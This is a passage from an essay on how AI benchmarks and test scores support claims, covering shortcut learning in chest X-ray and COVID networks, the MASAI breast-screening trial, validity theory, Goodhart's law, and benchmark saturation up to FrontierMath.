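Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861. A network can easily learn to do the same, because it can identify the hospital from the X-ray. A network trained to name the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Its cues included the labels that mark a patient's left or right side.

The researchers then tested the explanation directly by training the network on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which pneumonia was either equally common at both or far more common at one. The network scored about the same on pooled and Indiana X-rays when the rates were equal. When they differed, its pooled score rose but its Indiana score did not.

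The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, and the pooled figure was never a fair measure of how well it detected pneumonia. The other two rows therefore suggest that the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was not simply a failure to cope with a new hospital. The Indiana score is also rough, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

During the pandemic, many teams repeated the same mistake on a larger scale, training networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one public collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), rebuilt such systems and found that the networks were nearly perfect on new X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The networks relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the position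 of the patient's shoulders.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

This kind of progress led Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind SuperVision, the 2012 contest winner, to tell a 2016 conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

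The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are in short supply. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, Deena Mousa reported that September in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than at the time of Hinton's forecast, according to a New York Times article of May 2025. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a radiologist and an AI system to read most scans together.

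Radiologists do use the technology. The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models across its departments. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 48% of respondents used AI in their work, compared with 20% in 2018, though only a small share of members replied.

The forecast combined a claim about accuracy with a claim about jobs, and the jobs figures are weak evidence about accuracy. Mousa cites an older study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. Most approved AI products look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan. A program that beats a radiologist at finding pneumonia replaces a small part of the job, and if it makes scans cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them. Hinton was closer to the truth about accuracy, at least for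 some tasks, and breast screening provides the best evidence.

### The MASAI trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and nearly all the images show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could safely take over some of this reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports that 53,043 women remained in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the ordinary screening group after a few exclusions.

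*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software, Transpara, is a convolutional network. In the trial, Transpara gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test screening by software alone.

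An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that the new procedure was not missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports that 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that with all the women included, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

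But finding more cancers at screening is not enough, since some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These are cancers that the screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results.

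| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which they defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI support met this standard.

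Some reports claimed more than the trial establishes. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no reduction, and the p-value was 0.41. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

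The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early could have helped if they would otherwise have turned up at a later screening. If they would never have caused symptoms, treatment did the women no good.

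The position paper takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That view is reasonable, but the evidence is not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can also grow very slowly. If the software mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, later screenings should find fewer cancers among the women who had AI support.

Even on the cautious reading, this is a considerable success, and few other uses of image recognition have evidence this good. In a randomised trial with over 100,000 women, screening that required far less work from radiologists was at least about as safe as the usual method.

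Larger but less controlled evidence points the same way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany's programme. Radiologists found about 18% more cancers with AI support, without recalling more women for further tests. They chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, adding software as an independent third reader improved on the usual two radiologists.

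### Before the picture and after the answer

A test set consists of existing pictures and their labels, so it cannot measure what happens before a picture is taken or after the network gives its answer. The results in the Thai clinics and the Swedish trial depended on those things. A better test set could have included darker photographs of retinas, but it could not have shown that a rejected photograph costs a patient a day's wages, or how radiologists would respond to the software's marks on a mammogram.

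Mammograms are hard to label correctly. If both radiologists miss a cancer, the mammogram goes into the archive as healthy, and a network that flags it appears to be wrong. The label can be corrected only when the cancer is found later, which is one reason the MASAI researchers had to wait two years for their main result.

Thresholds need local checks too. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes running a breast-screening system at 12 London sites without letting its answers affect patients. The researchers watched for distribution shift and adjusted the system's thresholds as they learned how many women it would recall at those sites. They could not have chosen a threshold from an AUC, because it summarises the ranking over all possible thresholds. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system then found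 a larger share of cancers than the first human reader, with lower but statistically equivalent specificity.

Using a system may also affect the skills of the people who work with it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out polyps. In examinations done without the software, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. If the doctors did lose some skill, any later trial comparing them with the software would use a lower human baseline.

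## What a score can support in principle

A network's error rate on a set of photographs measures only its performance on those photographs. Using it to support a claim about what machines can do requires further inferences, and each one needs a premise that the score cannot establish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) separates these inferences for ImageNet, using methods that psychologists developed for interpreting school and intelligence tests. The table applies this approach to the inference from "4.94% is below 5.1%" to "machines see better than people".

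| Conclusion | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The network had a lower error than Karpathy on the photographs tested | They followed the same scoring rule on equally hard photographs |
| It would have a lower error on all photographs collected in the ImageNet way | The test photographs are a large random sample and played no part in building the network |
| It is better at naming objects | The result holds for other photographs and scoring rules, and the classes cover the objects that matter |
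| It sees better | People and machines that name objects well are also good at other visual tasks, such as judging distance |
| It would do better at work that requires sight | Success at the work depends mainly on accuracy, and the test counts mistakes roughly as the work does |

In February 2015, the results did not support generalizing from the tested photographs to all photographs of that kind, because the gap between the network's error rate and Karpathy's was within the margin of error for his sample. Microsoft's 3.57% error rate in December was low enough to support that generalization. By then, researchers had been comparing designs on the same photographs for years, so the photographs had some influence on how the networks were built. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such reuse does not always invalidate the inference, though it can greatly widen the margin of error. The ImageNetV2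 results suggest that it did little harm here.

The claim is also about people, so similar premises apply to the human side. One trained volunteer is not a random sample of people.

The later steps have less support. Networks did much worse on ObjectNet, ImageNet tests no visual task except naming, and the clinics in Thailand had trouble with a system that was more sensitive than specialists. A long argument can also be weak when each step is fairly plausible. If each of the four steps after the first row independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. If a step fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

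### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists use "validity" to mean how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An ImageNet score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

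Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. ImageNet's photographs vary widely in pose, lighting and background, so they cover the naming of objects in web photographs fairly well, although dogs are overrepresented. They do not cover "visual understanding", which Salaudeen and colleagues take to include spatial reasoning, context, and cause and effect.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts another result that people care about. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on 12 other sets of web pictures almost perfectly, but among recent networks it barely predicted how well they graded diabetic eye disease.

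External validity is whether a finding holds in other settings. For ImageNet, this depends on whether the finding concerns a trained network or a design. A trained network may do much worse on photographs from a new source, though the same design may do well if it is retrained on photographs from that source. Salaudeen and colleagues count only results from retraining when they assess whether ImageNet shows that a design can learn to predict labels.

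Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or skill at recognising objects. Researchers check whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and whether they are unaffected by unrelated things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to mathematics tests for language models. If these tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should at least partly rise and fall together.

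ImageNet has clear problems with discriminant validity. A network can gain points by learning which of several correct labels the organisers happened to use, and people can lose them by forgetting that a class is on the list, which is a failure of performance more than of competence.

How much of this matters depends on the claim, and Salaudeen and colleagues compare three. If the claim is only that a design can learn to predict ImageNet's labels, construct validity isn't needed, because the score measures exactly that. If the claim is that networks learn visual features useful for other tasks, the gains from fine-tuning are good evidence, though some of the features may be specific to ImageNet. They find little support for the claim that a network has visual understanding, since it can exploit biases in the dataset without understanding a scene.

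### When a proxy replaces the thing itself

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows how a program can predict its target well and still fail at its purpose. Some American health systems use programs to choose patients for extra care. The patients with the greatest needs should benefit most, but many of the programs predict the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's needs, because cost is easy to measure. Black patients often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less money was spent on them. Ziad Obermeyer and others found that only 18% of the patients selected by one program were Black. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

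ImageNet scores a model on whether its answer matches the label under which the organisers found the photograph, which is a proxy for recognising the object. The audits showed that this label is wrong for about one photograph in eight, and in those cases a correct answer doesn't match it.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that tests can give similar results because they share a fault. American courts use programs to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. One widely used program counts new arrests, so its scores would probably match those of other programs that count arrests, even though all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest. The same caution applies to the 12 datasets on which networks with higher ImageNet scores also did better, since they all came from the web, as ImageNet did.

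One remedy is to define the ability before building the test. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test, without first writing a precise definition. For object recognition, a definition would have to state how specific the names should be, such as whether "dog" is good enough for a whippet.

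### Benchmarks presented as general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure a general ability. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Some of its rooms are oddly specific, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

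ImageNet is one of the two main examples Raji and colleagues use. Fei-Fei Li described it in retrospect as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", but its classes came from 12 branches of WordNet, a dictionary built for a different purpose. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Shreya Shankar and others, which traced 45% of the photographs in an earlier version to the United States, 1% to China and 1.2% to India. Companies make similar claims about other benchmarks. When one of its language models passed the human score on the SuperGLUE benchmark in January 2021, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

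A finite test can support a general claim. A poll of 1,500 people, for example, can measure opinion in a whole country if the pollsters choose them at random from all its residents. ImageNet's organisers could do something similar for photographs, because they drew the training and test sets from one pool. But there is no complete list of visual tasks to draw from, so nobody can show that naming objects is a representative one. Raji and colleagues are therefore right about vision in general, but their argument does not count against narrower claims, and they recommend reserving benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.

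*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how newer benchmarks deal with these problems. For the study, 29 specialists reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
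| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when papers defined the ability, 47.8% of the definitions were of contested abilities, such as "harmlessness". Convenient questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

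The counts are approximate. When second reviewers went through 46 of the papers, their answers and the original ones had an average kappa of only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

The ImageNet contest meets these standards well. In 2014 its organisers reported a margin of error for each leading system, sorted the errors by cause, and tested two people. People who later quoted the result did most of the exaggerating.

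### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen without any cheating. Suppose that a system's score is the sum of its real skill and a test-specific part, such as a knack for guessing which valid label is the official one. Suppose also that the two parts vary independently from system to system, each following a normal curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{skill}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$. The average share of the winner's lead that comes from skill is then

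$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{skill}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{skill}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2}$$

The best of 100 systems typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The table compares an early contest, where teams use very different methods, with a late one, where everyone has copied the best designs.

| | Early contest | Late contest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of skill | 2 points | 0.5 points |
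| Standard deviation of the test-specific part | 1 point | 1 point |
| Winner's lead over the average score | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Part of the lead that comes from skill | 4.5 points | 0.6 points |

Although both contests use the same test, choosing the highest score mostly selects for skill in the early contest and for the test-specific part of the score in the late one.

Selecting changes by score can make a system worse. If a change adds one point to the test-specific part of the score but removes half a point of skill, the score rises by half a point, and a team that selects by score will keep the change.

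ImageNet results show signs of a mild form of this. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, a one-point gain on the official labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the corrected labels among weaker networks, but only 0.51 among stronger ones. If accuracy on the corrected labels were the same as skill, the formula would imply that the variance of the test-specific part was about a sixth of the variance of skill in the weaker group and about equal to it in the stronger group. This estimate is rough because the corrected labels also have faults.

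Even in the late contest, the winner is somewhat more skilled than the average system. Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust small differences among heavily tuned systems, but it doesn't make large ones meaningless. Tuning to the test could not plausibly explain the fall in error from 28.2% to 3.57%.

### Skill that developers buy with data

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that even a perfect measure of skill would not measure intelligence. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. In the extreme case, a table of every possible test question and its answer would get a perfect score but be useless for any other question. Chollet therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it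 gets.

The ImageNet comparison doesn't measure how efficiently each side learned the classes, which is essential by this definition. The networks trained on about 1,280 photographs per class, while Karpathy had 13, or about a hundredth as many. But he had been looking at objects all his life and already knew most of the classes, so that ratio doesn't measure his efficiency either. A fair comparison needs objects new to both sides, like the computer-generated shapes that Cowley and colleagues used. When those shapes were hard to tell apart, people learned far more from a single example than the network did.

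The experiments with noisy pictures also support Chollet's view, because training networks on one kind of noise rarely made them better at classifying pictures with another kind.

The main objection to Chollet's distinction is that most users need skill and do not care how a system got it. A hospital has no reason to reject an accurate program because it trained on 100,000 scans. More data can also give a system a wider range of skills, as it did for CLIP. The distinction matters most for tasks with little or no training data, and for forecasts of how soon machines will learn them. The 2015 result showed what a network could do with more than a million labelled photographs, but it was weak evidence about how quickly a network could learn anything else.

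### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms but still defends benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay of the same title for the institute. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years. Designs that did well on ImageNet usually did well elsewhere too, even though this repeated use should have made the results worthless.

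Part of his case is historical. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of AI, gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Projects like this kept falling short, and the American defence research agency DARPA, which paid for many of them, struggled to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it began to organise research around shared data, a fixed task and a hidden test. Raji and colleagues, who criticise what benchmarks became, agree that this helped. Researchers in speech recognition and translation could now check an idea every hour instead of about twice a year.

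A shared test can also settle arguments. Before 2012, most computer vision researchers did not expect neural networks to beat the established methods. SuperVision's large lead that year changed their minds faster than a theoretical argument probably could have.

Hardt argues that the ranking of systems usually carries over from one dataset to another while their accuracy usually does not, and that rankings are therefore the main scientific product of a benchmark. Recht and colleagues found this pattern in accuracy and rankings with ImageNetV2.

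*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested whether ImageNet rankings hold on a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, except in size. Six well-known architectures, trained from random weights on its noisy web images, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative gains. Six architectures can finish in 720 different orders, so a match by luck is very unlikely. But the architectures range from AlexNet to networks about ten years newer, so this was an easy test, and it does not show that rankings hold for models with similar scores.

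*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 network designs by training each one separately on ImageNet and several other datasets. Errors on ImageNet correlated strongly with errors on pictures of insects and moderately with errors on skin lesions. On three other datasets, designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do worse than average, and some of the very best did extremely badly. ImageNet rankings therefore often carry over to other datasets, but not reliably enough for a developer working with unusual pictures to skip testing.

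Hardt doubts that rankings are as stable for language models. Developers train these models on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may have been trained on more questions like those in the test. Many language benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which others are included, a problem ImageNet did not have. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place, and model A beats model B on two tasks but loses to it on a third. A ranks first if they are the only models. If two new models place between B and A on the third task and below both on the others, B moves ahead of A, although neither model's scores have changed.

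| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with only B in the test | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, with only A in the test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after two weaker models join | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after two weaker models join | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

The newcomers finish last on the first two tasks but rank below B and above A on the third. This puts B ahead overall, although neither A nor B has changed.

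### Claims that need a ranking and claims that need a level

Hardt's defence works for claims about which system or design is better. Many claims about AI progress need more, such as a level of accuracy that holds outside the test.

| Claim | What it needs | Support from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Residual networks are a better design than AlexNet | A ranking of designs | Strong |
| Recognition of web photographs improved from 2012 to 2017 | A ranking of systems over time | Strong |
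| Progress was faster in one year than in another | A scale on which equal gains mean the same | Weak |
| A network is accurate enough for a clinic | A level, measured on the clinic's own pictures | None |
| Networks are better than people at naming objects | A ranking that includes people | Depends on the photographs and classes |

Claims about the speed of progress depend on how one measures improvement. The winning error fell from 16.4% to 11.7% in 2013, and from 6.7% to 3.57% in 2015. Progress was faster in 2013 when measured in percentage points (4.7 against 3.1), but faster in 2015 when measured by the share of errors removed (47% against 29%). The winners rank in the same order under both measures, so the ranking cannot be used to choose between them.

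Deciding whether to use a system requires knowing its absolute level of performance, and the level needed depends on the use. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but that a program for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones might need 99% or more. Laws can also depend on absolute performance, since knowing that one model ranks above another does not establish that either is dangerous. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which AI models pose a systemic risk.

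Hardt's argument about rankings does not clearly extend to the claim that networks passed people, because the evidence that rankings carry over comes from comparing networks with other networks, which learn from similar data and make many of the same mistakes. People did not fit this pattern in the 2020 test by Shankar and colleagues. The network FixRes scored above two of the five people on the original ImageNet photographs and below all five on ImageNetV2. The three networks listed with them kept the same order on both sets.

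## The record of many benchmarks

ImageNet is one of thousands of AI benchmarks. Several research groups now study the benchmarks themselves to find out how quickly scores rise, how long a test stays useful, and whether many scores together can support claims that a single score cannot. Most people see this record as a chart that compares models with people on many tests.

### Charts with a line for human performance

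Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) has such a chart for nine benchmarks. (HAI is the Stanford institute that publishes the AI Index.) The chart divides each year's best score by the human score, so the human baseline is a horizontal line at 100%. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* instead puts people at 0 and the first system at −100. If $s$ is a system's score, $h$ the human score and $s_0$ the first system's score, this scale is

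$$100 \times \frac{s-h}{h-s_0}$$

The table applies both scales to the ImageNet contest, with Karpathy's 94.9% top-5 accuracy as the human score.

| | 2010 winner | 2016 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 71.8% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy as a share of Karpathy's | 76% | 102% |
| Scale from −100 to 0, starting in 2010 | −100 | +9 |
| Errors compared with Karpathy's | 5.5 times as many | 41% fewer |

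The 2016 winner's lead over Karpathy looks negligible as 102% of his accuracy and large as 41% fewer errors, though both figures are correct. Dividing accuracies also makes weak systems look closer to human level than they are. The 2010 winner seems three quarters of the way there, although it made more than five times as many mistakes as Karpathy. Results on the other scale depend on where the series starts. If it started with the 2012 winner, the 2016 winner's score would be +19 instead of +9.

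The scale can also get lost when people repeat the figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The same chapter reports that the best model in February 2026 solved 76.8% of the problems, so "close to 100%" is apparently a share of the human score. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated that performance "jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which most readers would take as the share of problems solved.

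### From a benchmark to a basic task

The 2024 chart led to a headline in *Nature*, "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". According to the article, AI systems "very nearly match or exceed human performance" in tasks including image classification and reading comprehension. Stanford HAI had been slightly more careful, writing that AI had surpassed people on several benchmarks, "including some in image classification". But its report had already treated the task itself as a benchmark by listing "image classification in 2015". Our World in Data likewise labels ImageNet "Image recognition" and SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, "Nuanced language interpretation".

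The essay *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* argues that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability, for four reasons. A model may have trained on the test questions, it may have trained on questions so similar that answering takes little reasoning, it may use shortcuts, or its score may not predict real-world performance the way a person's would. For ImageNet, the last two matter most, as ObjectNet and the experiments with backgrounds showed. The objection is correct, but it does not establish how well a given score predicts performance outside the benchmark.

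Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* errs in the other direction by understating what networks can do. The networks' progress on ImageNet carried over to the new photographs in ImageNetV2, and a flaw in how those photographs were matched to the originals explains much of the drop in accuracy. Karlsson takes the drop as evidence that networks are good only at ImageNet's own photographs. Networks had also passed the best of the five people on ImageNet in 2022, but he writes that trained people still do better than models.

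### Who set the human baseline

The 100% line represents different people on each benchmark. The next table gives three examples, with scores from the AI Index for the two newer tests.

| Benchmark | Source of the human score | Human score | Best model | Best model, human = 100% | Perfect score, human = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | Karpathy | 94.9% | 97.0% (2016) | 102% | 105% |
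| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | expert validators | 81.2% | 93.0% (2025) | 115% | 123% |
| MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% (2026) | just under 100% | 113% |

On MMMU, a model has to match the best expert to reach the human baseline, and would reach it sooner if the baseline were an average expert. Human scores also depend on the test conditions. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%, but the experts had only 15 minutes per question and would probably have done better with more time.

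The problem appeared earlier with SQuAD, which asks a system to find the phrase in a Wikipedia passage that answers a question. According to the AI Index, a system first exceeded SQuAD's human baseline in 2017. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues, who made SQuAD, collected several people's answers to each question and scored one against the others. People lost points mostly by choosing a slightly longer or shorter phrase, not by misunderstanding the passage. A system trained on thousands of such answers can learn how long a phrase annotators usually choose, much as image networks learned which of several correct labels the organisers tended to use.

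In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE. They found that people had often answered only a small sample of the questions given to the systems, that the answer keys contained errors, and that the benchmarks' makers had reported little about the annotators' pay or training. They concluded that the scores did not justify claims of superhuman language understanding. The 2014 ImageNet comparison had most of the same faults.

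### When benchmarks stop separating models

In 2022, Ott and colleagues mapped 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. They found that scores on a large fraction quickly approached the maximum, while many other benchmarks never came into wide use. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. The later audits imply that even a system that made no mistakes could hardly score higher, because of faults in the official labels.

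Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model might still score clearly higher than the rest. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models can outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

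To measure saturation, they compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} \qquad S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

SE estimates how much the gap could vary by chance. $S$ is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with SE, and close to 0 if it is large. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. A cluster of equally poor models also gets a high value.

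By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation ($S \geq 0.7$), and 14 of these had very high saturation ($S \geq 0.9$). These counts depend heavily on the $\sqrt{n}$ in the first formula. The usual standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. For example, the AI Index gives a best score of 91.16% and a fifth-best of 88.6% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with about 12,000 questions. $S$ is about 0.67 with $\sqrt{n}$ but practically zero with $n$, because a gap of 2.6 points on 12,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

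The same thing happens with the 2014 ImageNet contest, where the index for the top two teams alone is about 0.90, although the organisers' own resampling clearly separated them. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

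| Feature | Link with saturation |
|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old had saturated, and 54.5% of those over five |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated |
| Hidden test questions (4 of 60) | No difference found |
| Multiple choice or free answers | No difference found |
| English only | More saturated, but these benchmarks were older |
| Written or selected by experts | Less saturated at similar ages |
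| Known faults, such as wrong answers | More saturated, but these benchmarks were older |

When the team considered all the features together, age and size had the most consistent links to the index $S$. But the simple trend with age was not statistically significant, and the effect of size is partly built into the index, since a larger $n$ lowers $S$ for any given gap. The finding that secrecy does not help is based on four benchmarks, too few to rule out a considerable benefit.

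Saturation can be good news if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task. Of the image benchmarks discussed so far, ImageNet-R comes closest to meeting these conditions, with a top score of 96.5% on paintings, toys and other likenesses.

### Two tests built to be hard

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,700 very difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, designed to favour human experts over AI. The best accuracy rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the gain at 30 percentage points and cites it as evidence that AI is outpacing its benchmarks. The report adds that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. Humanity's Last Exam, however, was still far from saturated at 38.3%.

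Scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath rose even faster. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each problem in its top level, Tier 4, took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to develop. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Epoch AI reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months, while the error in the ImageNet contest took seven years to fall from 28.2% to 2.25%.

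The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to those 19 earned no credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 60% of the sound problems. The rise to 97.6% is still very large, but smaller than the raw scores suggest. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly similar, as Northcutt and colleagues had found when they removed label errors from ImageNet.

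According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI called FrontierMath's original error rate "comparable to error rates in other major ML benchmarks like ImageNet". This comparison is generous, because the audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, while ImageNet's official label is wrong for about 12% of the validation photographs, including the nearly 4% that fit none of its classes. The figures match only if one also counts ImageNet photographs whose label is correct but not the only correct one.

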